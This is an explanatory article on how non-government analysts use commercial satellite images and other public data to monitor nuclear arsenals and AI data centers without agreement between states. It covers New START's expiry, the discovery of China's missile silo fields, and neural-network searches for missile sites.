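# Independent open-source monitoring of weapons and AI programs without agreement between states

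## Monitoring without consent and how it differs from treaty verification

In independent open-source monitoring, people outside government observe a state's or company's activities without its agreement, using data that anyone can obtain or buy. Most of the data are commercial satellite images, and much of the rest comes from trade records, budget documents, state television and social media. This monitoring has focused mainly on nuclear weapons. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes how Korda and other researchers without security clearances identified sites for 320 new missile silos in northern China in 2021, more than double the number Russia operates. Since 2025, a few groups have used the same methods to monitor the large data centers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models.

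### Observing, judging and enforcing

Checking compliance with an arms agreement involves monitoring, verification and enforcement. *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age*, by Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues, uses "monitoring" for gathering evidence of what the other side is doing and "verification" for the policy judgment about whether that conduct complies with the agreement. Enforcement is the response to a breach. Under these definitions, photographing a Chinese silo field is monitoring but not verification, because China has never accepted a limit on silos.

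Russia's nuclear arsenal in 2024 helps show which parts of monitoring depend on a treaty. Under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, neither side could deploy more than 1,550 strategic (roughly, long-range) nuclear warheads. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. It stopped sending data and kept inspectors out, but said it would respect the limits. American analysts had to rely on satellites and their government's other sensors. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) states with high confidence that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. The department could not confirm, however, that Russia had stayed within the 1,550-warhead limit. Russia was close to that limit at its last data update, probably stayed close for much of 2024, and may have exceeded it by a small number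 for part of the year.

Up to a point, observation did not need Russia's cooperation. It was enough to rule out a large breach, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that the suspicion of a small one also came from American sensors.

The treaty provided both the limit and the detailed evidence needed to judge compliance. The two governments chose the limit of 1,550 warheads, and it means little without their counting rules, under which a bomber counts as one warhead whatever its load and a missile counts for as many as it actually carries. Twice a year each side declared its totals, with missile warheads broken down by base, and inspectors checked individual missiles against what the host country had declared. Without the declarations and inspections, the State Department had no baseline to reason from, although it conceded that even restored inspections would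 have left some doubt about the exact count.

Enforcement fared worst, as Russia refused to convene the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes. The United States raised its concerns several times and withheld its own data in return, which it called a lawful countermeasure. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it would keep to the limits and declined to discuss the matter. The treaty gave the United States standing to complain and a lawful way to retaliate, but neither produced the warhead count.

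Ulrich and colleagues hold that only the states party to an agreement can make the verification judgment. This is true of the formal finding, which has legal and diplomatic consequences, but private analysts also publish opinions on compliance. For example, the Federation of American Scientists published *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. Opinions of this kind still depend on an agreement between states, because they use figures that the two governments exchanged and released under the treaty.

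### National technical means and the promise of 1972

In treaty language, the American sensors in the Russian example are "national technical means," a government's own satellites and other remote sensors for monitoring other states from outside their territory. Negotiators deliberately left the term undefined to keep some freedom over methods, but everyone understood satellite photography to be a large part of it.

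In Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to use its remote monitoring sensors in keeping with international law, not to interfere with the other's, and not to deliberately hide things from them. The ban on concealment did not require either side to change existing practices of construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul. The two governments put the same terms into their Interim Agreement on offensive weapons, whose text the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reproduces. The physicists Garwin and Sagdeev, one American and one Soviet, credit the missile-defense treaty with setting the precedent of states openly acknowledging that monitoring from a distance was acceptable and banning interference with it.

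Each side's satellites were already observing the other before the bargain, so the bargain did not grant permission to look. Instead, each side gave up the two obvious responses, attacking the satellites and hiding objects from them.

The two countries renewed the promise in Article X of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (New START), with exceptions for cover or concealment at missile bases and for shelters against the weather. Both treaties protect the other party's national technical means, but they do not mention commercial satellites or a researcher's right to buy images from them. Outsiders still benefited, because commercial satellites could also photograph test ranges left open to spy satellites. China was never a party to these treaties. It built its new silos under inflatable domes, which, by Korda's account, kept off the desert weather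 and also hid the work from image analysts.

### How outsiders came to have similar pictures

The idea that citizens might help police arms agreements predates satellite observation, on which governments had a near monopoly for about two decades. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a workshop report from Princeton University, traces the idea to a 1946 essay by the physicist Leo Szilard. Another physicist, Joseph Rotblat, revived it in 1992 under the name "societal verification". He wanted treaties to give citizens a right and a duty to report their own government's violations. States have never agreed to this; negotiators of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons considered such a clause and left it out. Instead, people began monitoring other countries' governments from a distance, without any treaty right to do so.

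Satellite images made monitoring without consent possible. The United States launched the first Landsat, a civil satellite for mapping land and crops, in July 1972, two months after the signing of the missile-defense treaty. Each pixel in its images covered about 80 meters, enough to show a reservoir or the spread of a city. France's SPOT satellite reduced that to 10 meters in 1986, and news organizations used SPOT and Landsat pictures of the Chernobyl reactor that spring, while Soviet officials were still saying little. In the early 1990s American and Russian firms began selling images from spy satellites, and in 1995 the US government released its archive from Corona, a reconnaissance program of the 1960s and early 1970s. John Pike's Public Eye program at the Federation of American Scientists used the commercial images and the Corona archive to inform public debate about arsenals. In 1999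 a private American company launched Ikonos and sold its images, with one-meter pixels, to ordinary customers. By 2017 another American company, Planet, was photographing nearly all the Earth's land every day with a fleet of small satellites, at three to four meters per pixel.

Korda writes that in 2026 several companies sold satellite images at a resolution of 25 centimeters or better, fine enough to show people. He says others could image the entire globe daily at 50 centimeters. This probably means that they could photograph any chosen place on any day, since covering the whole globe at that resolution would be a far larger task. In 2010 most companies offered about one meter, at which an analyst could spot an aircraft on a runway but not identify its type.

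### What the images can show

A satellite's usefulness to an analyst depends mostly on its resolution and revisit rate. Resolution is the ground distance covered by one pixel, so a smaller figure means more detail. Revisit rate is how often a satellite or group of satellites can photograph the same place. A sharp camera photographs a narrow strip of ground, so covering more of the Earth more often requires either a coarser camera or many more satellites. Which measure matters more depends on the target. A silo field takes years to build, so one good image a month will record its progress. A missile on a truck can leave its garage and return between two daily passes, so tracking it requires more frequent images.

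Optical images are photographs taken in reflected sunlight, so they don't work at night or through cloud. They show shape, color, shadow and layout, and non-specialists can understand them, which explains much of their public effect.

Radar works in both conditions. The satellite sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes as it moves. A computer can then combine echoes from many positions into one sharp image, as if the antenna were hundreds of meters or even kilometers long. This technique is called synthetic aperture radar. The images are gray, speckled and hard to read, but they are very useful for comparison. If the satellite passes again on the same track, software can match the two sets of echoes and mark where the ground surface has changed, even by amounts too small to see in a photograph. Korda gives the example of a road into a military facility. The optical image shows that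 the road exists, and the radar comparison shows that something disturbed it between two dates. The radar alone cannot show whether the cause was construction or heavy vehicles.

Thermal images record the heat that surfaces give off, so they help show whether a site is operating, which the other two types reveal only indirectly. A running reactor warms the river or sea where it discharges its cooling water, and a busy data center has warm cooling equipment on its roof or beside the building. Thermal images are much coarser than optical ones. The current Landsat satellites measure heat in 100-meter pixels, larger than many buildings. The British company SatVu launched a thermal satellite with 3.5-meter pixels in 2023 but lost the use of it within about six months.

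All three record only exteriors. An analyst can measure a building, date its construction and perhaps tell whether it is operating, but must infer what is inside.

### Who does the work and who pays

The monitoring groups are small, and most are in the United States and Western Europe. The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project founded in 1945, publishes the estimates of nuclear arsenals that journalists and many governments use. In 2010 an official figure provided an unusually clear check on one of them. Hans Kristensen and Robert S. Norris had settled on 5,100 warheads for the American stockpile and were about to publish when the Obama administration declassified the true figure, 5,113. The United States is the most open of the nuclear powers, so the close match is weaker evidence that an estimate for China would be accurate. Individual donors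 and four foundations pay for this work. The federation names the foundations as Ploughshares, Prospect Hill, New-Land and the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Carnegie money also paid for a course in July 2025 to train new analysts, who can need years to become competent, according to the federation's *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts*.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, part of a graduate institute in Monterey, California, attracted wide attention for finding a North Korean missile factory. The Institute for Science and International Security in Washington is best known for tracking Iran's uranium enrichment. Both depend on grants from foundations and sometimes governments. Open Nuclear Network, in Vienna, began as a program of the American foundation One Earth Future and has focused on the Korean peninsula. The International Institute for Strategic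 Studies (IISS) in London, which publishes an annual count of the world's armed forces, has more varied sources of income, with money coming from governments, companies, foundations and conferences.

Epoch AI is the newest of the six and the only one that works full time on AI. It is a nonprofit that estimates how much computing power AI developers have and use, and it now tracks the construction of large data centers through satellite images and public permits. Its main funder has been Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. It has also done paid work for AI companies, including OpenAI, which is a potential conflict of interest when it publishes figures on them.

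"Independent" therefore means outside government, not free of interests. Governments are often the largest buyers of commercial images, so the companies that supply researchers depend partly on government contracts. The Princeton workshop's organizers worry in *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* that, because skills and money are concentrated in a few Western countries, analysts tend to study the sites that Washington and its allies already regard with suspicion. Al-Sayed (2024), in *Citizen Monitoring and the Entrenchment of the Nuclear Order*, goes further and argues that such monitoring helps to legitimize the strongest nuclear states. These influences don't make a given measurement wrong, but they do affect which measurements exist. A record with many Iranian and North Korean sites and few American ones is a poor guide to which countries are building the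 most.

Korda reports, however, that diplomats value outside estimates because they can discuss them with foreign counterparts without revealing secrets. He works for the group that produces many of those estimates, but his claim seems plausible because classified photographs are hard to share in negotiations.

### What ended in February 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on February 5, 2026. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and a total of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

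The United States and Russia exchanged a great deal of information under New START while the arrangement lasted. By early 2021, they had carried out 328 inspections and sent each other 21,727 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that in the inspections that mattered most for verifying warhead numbers, inspectors arrived at short notice, chose one missile and counted the warheads on it. The hosts could cover the warheads to protect their design, provided inspectors could still count them.

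Much of this had stopped before the expiry date. Inspections ceased in 2020 with the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and the data exchange broke down in 2023. In 2026 the two countries lost the legal ceiling, the right to demand that inspections and data exchange resume, and the promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. Losing that promise may prove the most dangerous. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, Erin Dumbacher warns that if an early-warning satellite stops working, analysts could now suspect that an attack is under way.

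Nothing has replaced the treaty. Russian officials said on February 11 that they would observe the old limits as long as the United States did, and President Trump has called for a new and better treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). On November 19 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement contained no steps toward limits. Some researchers propose "cooperative technical means", in which states would help one another's satellites see agreed items instead of relying on on-site inspectors, but that too would need an agreement.

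Outside analysts can fill only part of the gap. The United States and Russia both hold spare warheads and have room for them on missiles already in service. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both deployed arsenals could nearly double if each country loaded as many as it could, though its analysts think this highly unlikely. Much of the loading would take place under silo lids and inside submarines, where satellites can't see it. Private analysts can still follow a good deal of the activity around new silos, submarines and bomber bases. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START talks, told the Council on Foreign Relations that commanders will probably ask for more weapons as the range of estimates widens.

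Transparency with Russia has been lost, and with China it hardly existed. NTI's *The End of New START* notes that China has never joined an agreement limiting strategic nuclear arms. No comparable treaty covers AI programs. Rival states have not agreed to limit computing power, and they do not exchange declarations about it or admit inspectors to each other's data centers. How much of this missing transparency can outsiders provide without the states' agreement?

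## Identifying weapons sites in commercial satellite images

High-resolution satellite images cover too little ground and cost too much for an analyst to search a whole country with them, so the analyst first needs a reason to look in a particular place. Most of the work after that is comparing images from different dates to find new construction, and comparing new structures with ones of known purpose to identify them. Measurements and evidence from outside the images narrow the possibilities further. The analyst then has to state how uncertain the identification still is.

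### A tip-off at Natanz

On August 14, 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told a press conference in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. This gave analysts a reason to look for the sites in satellite images. The group provided the general location of Natanz and described the site as a plant for producing nuclear fuel. That could have meant a factory for assembling reactor fuel, which is much less useful to a bomb program than a uranium enrichment plant.

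David Albright and Corey Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security found Iran's Natanz site in commercial satellite images and published the images in December 2002. The images showed very large halls under construction below ground level. Albright and Hinderstein concluded that Iran probably meant the halls for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope needed for reactors or bombs. The timing was lucky, because Iran later buried the halls and new images would have shown little except earth.

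The exiles gave the location and made the accusation, and the image analysts identified the site's likely purpose. The images also provided a check on the exiles, who had a motive to exaggerate because they wanted to bring down the Iranian government. Neither group could show that the site had centrifuges, but International Atomic Energy Agency officials saw some when they visited in February 2003 and learned that Iran planned to install more than 50,000 underground.

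### Learning what a silo looks like

Chinese state television provided the first lead to the silo fields. Korda recounts that his colleague Hans Kristensen found a previously unknown training area for missile crews near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia, by matching features in a short broadcast about a military exercise to satellite images.

Kristensen then spent about two years mapping the training area, work he describes in the Federation of American Scientists' *China's Expanding Missile Training Area*. The area covers nearly 2,090 square kilometers. Google Earth's images of most of it were from 2013 and 2014, and sharp images from the American company Maxar were too expensive for a broad search. Kristensen spotted new structures using free images from the European Sentinel satellites, which are coarse but were updated every five days. He bought access to Maxar's images to look more closely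 at whatever had changed.

By February 2021 one analyst had found at least 16 missile silos under construction at Jilantai, in China. Silos are much easier to see during construction than once they are finished. The finished lids at Jilantai are about six meters across, and there is little else on the surface apart from a loading pad and a road wide enough for a missile truck to turn. At one site, images from August 2019 showed a hole six meters wide inside a shallower one of 14 to 15 meters. A month later a large shelter stood over it, but anyone who had seen the earlier images could tell that it covered a silo.

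The first shelters were solid buildings like garages. Around the start of 2021, Chinese builders put inflatable domes over another ten probable silos. The domes hid the details of the work, but their size made the sites far easier to find. They became what analysts call a signature, a visible or measurable feature that identifies a type of site. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* puts the area of the most common dome at about 4,125 square meters. In an image with three-meter pixels, such a dome fills roughly 460 pixels, while a finished silo lid is two pixels wide.

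### Yumen, Hami and Ordos

Decker Eveleth found the first field near Yumen, in the northwestern province of Gansu. He was then an undergraduate at Reed College in Oregon, according to the newsletter Core Memory, and had been a fellow at the James Martin Center. He had worked with the center's Jeffrey Lewis on a list of China's missile units and their bases.

*Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) presents the evidence that the construction at Yumen was for missile silos. The domed shelters there matched those at Jilantai, and some images showed a circular excavation before the shelter covered it. Each site was about three kilometers from its nearest neighbor. Trenches, presumably for communications cables, ran from each of several partly buried buildings to ten silo sites, which suggested that the buildings were launch control centers. A single shelter would have proved little, since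 similar domes cover tennis courts in winter, but it is hard to think of a civilian reason for 120 of them in a desert, evenly spaced and connected by trenches in groups of ten.

Eveleth made the discovery in Planet's coarse but near-daily images. Lewis and Eveleth think it would have been impossible without them. They estimate that the field covers about 700 square miles. A typical sharp image covers about 30, so photographing the whole field once would have taken about two dozen of them, and the person ordering them would have needed to know the location already.

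The analysts first told journalists that construction had begun after February 2021, but later found from earlier images that it had started in March 2020. Their figure for the area also looks too large. In a triangular grid with three-kilometer spacing, each silo takes up about 7.8 square kilometers, so 120 silos need roughly 940 square kilometers (360 square miles). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives 1,110 square kilometers, which is much closer. Analysts may have drawn the boundary in different places.

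Korda found the second field within a month, near Hami in the Xinjiang region, at an earlier stage of construction. He and Kristensen counted domes at 14 sites and cleared ground at 19 more, then estimated a total of about 110 silos by extending the grid over the rest of the field. The War Zone covered the finding in *China Increasing Its Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silos By A Factor Of Ten*.

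The China Aerospace Studies Institute, which belongs to the US Air Force, reported the third field, near Ordos in Inner Mongolia, in August. The last of the three discoveries therefore came from inside government, though it too relied on satellite images that could be published. The table's first counts come from *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021), and its 2026 figures come from Kristensen and colleagues.

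| Field | Who published it, in 2021 | First count of silos | Count in 2026 | Area in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | James Martin Center, June 30 | 119 | 120 | 1,110 sq km |
| Hami | Federation of American Scientists, July 26 | 110 (projected) | 110 | 1,030 sq km |
| Ordos (also called Yulin or Hanggin Banner) | China Aerospace Studies Institute, August 12 | at least 29 | 90 | 830 sq km |

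The projection for Hami was right because the builders kept to the grid. The Ordos count tripled. Construction there had begun only in April or May 2021, the silos follow a looser pattern, and the domes are round instead of rectangular. Kristensen and Korda (2021) had counted about 40 silos by September and warned that the field might grow. An early count of a site like this measures construction so far and is weak evidence of the site's planned size.

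China did not confirm any of it, and its foreign ministry told the Associated Press in late July that it was not aware of the situation at Hami. Some people suggested that the sites were wind turbines. The Federation of American Scientists did find structures in a similar but tighter pattern at one place in northern China, and sharper images showed that those were wind turbines. At the suspected silo fields, that explanation was ruled out when builders took down the shelters. By late 2021 they had removed more than 40, counting those at Jilantai, exposing what looked like silo hatches on raised mounds, with small service buildings and wide-turning access roads. The federation still wrote "suspected" and "apparent" throughout its account and warned readers about confirmation bias.

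### Measuring what the pictures show

An analyst can measure length and width by counting pixels. Measuring the new silos at Jilantai ruled out the DF-5, China's older silo-based missile, which is too wide for them, as the Pentagon noted in its 2020 report on China's military. Analysts could not tell from the same measurement whether the silos were for the DF-41 or the DF-31A, which are both slimmer.

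Height is harder to measure because the camera looks down from above. The usual solution is to measure a shadow, and *Arms Control Wonk*, the blog that Lewis founded, has published guides to doing this in Google Earth since 2008, which Arms Control Wonk's *Open-source intelligence* collects. On level ground,

height = length of shadow × tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon.

Analysts can calculate a structure's height from the length of its shadow and the sun's angle, which they can work out from the image's date, time and coordinates. For example, if a flat-roofed cover over a silo casts a 12-meter shadow when the sun is 35 degrees above the horizon, the cover is about 8.4 meters high (12 × tan 35°).

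The main error comes from deciding where the shadow begins and ends. With half-meter pixels, a one-pixel mistake at each end changes the measured length by a meter, so the height could be anywhere from 7.7 to 9.1 meters. Slopes matter nearly as much. If the ground falls away from the building by three degrees along the shadow, the shadow lengthens and the formula overstates the height by about 0.6 meters. An analyst who publishes "8.4 meters" from such an image is claiming too much, but "roughly 8 or 9 meters" is reasonable and often precise enough for the argument.

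In 2024, a rough estimate of height was enough to rule out missile loading at China's Yumen silo field. Between April and May, Kristensen and colleagues saw new covers over more than 30 finished silos. The covers were too low for loading, because a crew has to raise a missile upright to lower it into a silo. Kristensen and colleagues concluded that crews were probably repairing or replacing the lids. According to American intelligence reports from earlier that year, corruption had left some silos with lids that did not work properly.

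### Finding a second source

Evidence from outside the images matters most when it comes from people who could have known independently, as American officials could in 2021. After the Yumen report, the State Department did not dispute the finding and urged China to discuss ways of reducing nuclear risks. After the Hami report, US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, all but confirmed the discovery on Twitter, as the political scientists Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg describe in Good Authority. In August its commander, Admiral Charles Richard, called the construction a "strategic breakout," and Secretary of State Antony Blinken said China was departing sharply from its old strategy of minimum deterrence.

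Strategic Command has better satellites than any think tank. Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg think it probably knew of the fields long before and kept quiet, perhaps to protect its methods or to avoid pressure at home for a tougher line on China. Its confirmation is therefore good evidence, though it published no images of its own.

Official reports that support an open-source finding are not always independent of it. Kristensen and colleagues warn that government and private reports often build on one another's estimates without making this clear. The Pentagon's 2020 report, for instance, credited Kristensen with discovering silos at Jilantai, so it was only partly independent evidence that he was right.

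### Inferring a missile from its support vehicles

Loading a missile takes much less time than building a silo field, so a satellite may capture only part of it. In November 2026 the IISS published an analysis of what may have been the loading of a Sarmat missile at Uzhur, a missile base in Siberia. The Sarmat is a large intercontinental missile that Russia has been trying to bring into service for years.

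*Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service* (Shoaib, 2026) describes the main image, which Vantor (formerly Maxar's satellite business) took on June 6. It shows vehicles around an open area at one silo, but no missile is visible. One vehicle is a transloader, which carries sections of a missile to the silo and tips them upright. Its platform is raised and empty, so it may already have delivered its load. Another vehicle holds a red circular object similar to the protective covers Russian crews put on missile sections in transit. A crane stands nearby, and crews have used such cranes to fit the payload on other Russian missiles. The IISS inferred that a Sarmat (Satan II) may have been loaded, possibly with warheads.

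The inference is reasonable because the three pieces of equipment fit successive stages of one job, but each also has other explanations. An empty transloader looks the same before a missile goes in and after one comes out, and crews rehearse with dummy missiles. Inferring nuclear warheads from a crane is the weakest step, since the crane could just as well be lifting an inert payload.

A Russian official's statement makes loading in June more plausible. On May 12, after a successful test flight, the commander of Russia's missile forces told President Putin that the first Sarmat regiment would be in place at Uzhur by the end of 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Slates Sarmat ICBM Deployment for Late 2026* (2026). But Russian officials have been wrong about the Sarmat before. In September 2023, the head of the Russian space agency announced that it was on combat alert. The Federation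 of American Scientists' *Upgrade Underway for Russian Silos to Receive New Sarmat ICBM* points out that Putin contradicted this a month later, and that satellite images showed the first regiment's silos still under construction.

The missile's test record is another reason for caution. Arms Control Today's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* counts two confirmed successful flights, in April 2022 and May 2026, and at least three failures between them. Russia has previously waited for three successes before putting a long-range missile into service. The IISS also found new activity in October 2026 at a test silo at Dombarovsky, in southern Russia, but could not tell whether a third test had taken place or was still to come. Even if the June inference is correct, it shows only one loaded silo, while the federation expects Russia to deploy 46 missiles.

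One of the failures left much plainer evidence in satellite images from September 21, 2024, which showed a large crater where a Sarmat test silo had been at the Plesetsk launch site. According to *Sarmat Failure Casts Doubt on Russian Heavy ICBM* (Mutalov, 2024), Maxar concluded that the missile had exploded in the silo or just after launch.

### Silos, missiles and warheads

Commercial satellite images work best for large objects that stay outdoors. They showed 12 launch tubes on China's newest missile submarines, settling an argument in which some observers thought each submarine might carry 16 missiles. For truck-mounted missiles, analysts estimate the number of launchers by counting garages. Kristensen and colleagues used this method to estimate that China has about 28 mobile launchers for the DF-41, although the number of garages indicates how many launchers a base can hold, not how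 many are inside.

Images can also show that a weapons factory is growing, but not what it produces. Kristensen and colleagues cite new construction at Pingtong, where China is thought to make the plutonium cores of its warheads, and at Zitong, which makes and assembles other warhead parts. At Lop Nur, the old nuclear test site, images show drill rigs, spoil heaps and at least one new tunnel. They consider this activity significant, but not proof that China plans to resume explosive tests.

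It is still unclear how many of the 320 silos in the three fields contain missiles. The Pentagon said earlier that China had loaded at least some of them, and its 2025 report raised this to more than 100, the Federation of American Scientists notes. Kristensen and colleagues examined different types of satellite images from several companies and found no widespread loading at any of the fields. They do not conclude that the Pentagon is wrong, since crews could have loaded the missiles between satellite passes, but the Pentagon is the public's only source for the figure.

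Warhead numbers depend on official figures even more. Kristensen and colleagues' table *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) gives China about 620 warheads and assigns 150 of them to the new silos, but no image shows those 150. Kristensen and colleagues had to assign as many as 160 warheads to the silos to bring the forces they could observe up to the Pentagon's total of more than 600. The two totals agree partly because the private analysts adjusted theirs to fit, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

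The number of warheads also depends on the type of missile. Lewis and Eveleth expected the silos to hold the DF-41, which can probably carry up to three warheads. The Pentagon now says the loaded silos contain DF-31-class missiles, which Kristensen and colleagues count as carrying one warhead each. If every silo were full, they would hold up to 960 warheads with DF-41s or 320 with DF-31-class missiles, and the silos would look much the same from above.

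The images also don't show why China built so many silos. In 2021 Lewis leaned strongly toward thinking that it planned a shell game, moving a small number of missiles among many silos so that an attacker would have to target them all. The United States once planned 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles on this principle, and China reportedly dug fake silos in the 1980s. Eveleth, looking at the same images, was neutral. Kristensen and Korda thought a shell game was possible but asked why it would need more than one field. If the Pentagon is right that China has filled over 100 of 320 silos, that could mean a shell game or an unfinished program. Construction was continuing at all three fields in 2026.

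## How AI searches satellite images and documents

Analysts found the Chinese silo fields by eye, but software can now do much of the searching. It checks every part of a region and lists places for an analyst to examine. Governments have wanted such software for decades. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a think-tank report, describes how the US government's National Photographic Interpretation Center explored early computer methods during the Cold War, when its analysts had more satellite film than they could review.

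### Training a detector

*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) describes a search that followed steps that are still typical. The team searched about 94,000 square kilometers of southeastern China, roughly the size of Portugal, for sites that launch missiles at aircraft. These sites usually have four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post. A public list already gave the locations of 14 sites in the area.

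The researchers first collected labeled images of 94 Chinese sites outside the search area and, for each site, four of ground five kilometers away. Because 94 sites is very few, they started with a neural network already trained on 1.2 million everyday photographs to recognize objects. They also rotated, mirrored and shifted each site image until they had about 893,000 versions. This helped the network recognize a site at any angle, but could not help it recognize designs missing from the original 94.

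They then cut the search area into 19.7 million square tiles, each 256 meters wide, with enough overlap that at least one tile would contain most of any site. The network scored every tile, and the researchers kept the 9,278 that scored 99% or higher. Because a real site usually produces high scores in several overlapping tiles, a program merged neighboring tiles into 2,079 candidates and ranked them. The candidates covered about 0.15% of the land. People then reviewed each one and accepted or rejected it.

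Preparing the examples and training the network took about 23 hours of computer time, and scoring the tiles took about 13 hours on four graphics processors. Computing was therefore a minor obstacle even then. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) describes a later system that searched 119,000 square kilometers for fracking wells in two hours. Morić and Korda suggest in *Inspections without Inspectors* (2025) that similar software could count bombers under an agreed satellite inspection scheme.

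To measure how much human time the network saved, Marcum and colleagues had three students search the area by eye without it. The students found two sites missing from the public list, which brought the total to 16. Six other people checked the network's candidates. In the results below, recall is the share of real sites that a search finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are real sites.

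| Searchers | Method | Average time | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three students with about 700 hours of image work each | By eye | 60 hours | 85% | 95% |
| Four novices | Network's candidates | 42 minutes | 86% | 95% |
| Two people with at least 1,000 hours each | Network's candidates | 43 minutes | 94% | 100% |

After adjusting for a small difference in area, Marcum and colleagues calculate that the novices worked 81 times faster than the students, with almost the same accuracy. But the sample had only 16 sites, so each one counts for about six percentage points of recall, and one novice found only 11.

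All six people who used the candidates missed one site because the merging program had already discarded it. The network had given the site a score of 99.999%, but the program treated it as a stray because no neighboring tile scored high enough. A human check at the end of a search removes false alarms, but it can't recover a site that the software has dropped.

There may also have been sites that nobody found. Marcum and colleagues are extremely confident that there were only 16, because nine people searched and found no others. But six of the nine saw only the places the network had selected.

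### Why false alarms outnumber real sites

A detector can be right almost every time and still produce mostly false alarms, because nearly all ground is empty. Suppose that a region has 100,000 tiles and 20 of them contain a missile site. A detector with 95% recall finds 19 of the 20. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of empty tiles, it produces about 100 false alarms. Only 19 of its 119 alerts are real, so its precision is 16%. In general,

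precision = (recall × real sites) ÷ (recall × real sites + false alarm rate × empty tiles).

Now suppose the search covers 9.6 million tiles, about one for each square kilometer of China, and there are still only 20 sites. The same detector now produces about 9,600 false alarms, or roughly 500 for every real find.

An analyst can improve on this with a second filter or a smaller search area. The table shows the effect of a filter assumed to keep 95% of the real sites and 1% of the false alarms, and of searching only the most likely tenth of the country, such as flat land near a road or railway.

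| Search | Tiles | Real sites found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One region | 100,000 | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| Whole country | 9.6 million | 19 | 9,600 | 0.2% |
| Whole country, with second filter | 9.6 million | 18 | 96 | 16% |
| Likeliest tenth of the country | 960,000 | 19, if all 20 are there | 960 | 2% |

Narrowing the search area relies on a guess about where the other side builds, and the search will miss any site outside that area. The second filter seems better, but its calculated benefit depends on it making different mistakes from the detector. If both judge the same image in the same way, they will probably both mistake the same roundabout for a site.

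Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, tried a second filter on the same part of China. A newer network gave them 354 candidates, including all 16 real sites. They then ran separate detectors for the parts of a site (launch pads, missiles, launch vehicles and groups of vehicles) on images twice as sharp, and another small network combined the results. One version cut the list to 55 and kept all 16 sites, raising precision from 4.5% to 29%. A stricter version cut it to 26, with 58% precision, but lost a site. For a target this rare, the longer list is usually better, because checking 29 more places takes little work. The results probably overstate somewhat how well the method works, since they compared over 200 combinations of methods on the same 16 sites and reported the best.

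False alarms matter less when people can dismiss them quickly. In the 2017 study, only 0.7% of candidates were correct before human review, but the novices spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that pace, one person could review 9,600 false alarms in a little over three hours. The job would take far longer if each alert required a new high-resolution image or a day's research. Cannaday and colleagues also warn of "error fatigue", in which analysts tire of false alarms and lose faith in the software. They calculate that a detector with 99% accuracy, working on small tiles of half-meter imagery, would make 88,000 errors in 10,000 square kilometers.

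### Scarce examples, unfamiliar ground and expensive images

Secret sites are rare, so there are few real examples for training a detector, but researchers can sometimes make artificial ones. *Deep learning-based object detection of offshore platforms on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (2025) describes using synthetic training images to help detect oil and gas platforms and other structures at sea. If nobody has photographed a weapon, though, the accuracy of an artificial image depends on how well its maker guesses the design. A detector trained before 2021 would have had no examples of the inflatable domes that China put over its silos.

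Sites also differ between countries. Marcum and colleagues trained one network on examples from 2,209 sites around the world and another on only 94 Chinese sites. The first averaged 96.4% accuracy in a worldwide test, and the second averaged 98.2% in a Chinese test. The researchers suggest that detectors built for one country may work better. This is plausible, but they didn't give both networks the same test, and the Chinese test was probably easier because Chinese sites look more alike than sites worldwide.

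Getting detailed images can be a bigger obstacle than computing. Marcum and colleagues used one-meter images that the satellite company DigitalGlobe (later part of Maxar) provided through its charitable foundation, and they write that the study would have been impossible without them. They still left about 5,100 square kilometers out of the automated search because only coarser images were available there. That area contained none of the 16 known sites, but it was mostly thinly populated countryside, where a government might well hide something.

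The free Sentinel-2 images have pixels at least 10 meters wide, too coarse to show a missile launcher. Sharper images take longer to process, because halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels. The system that searched for fracking wells in two hours took 12 hours to search high-resolution images of Crimea, a much smaller area.

### Looking for changes

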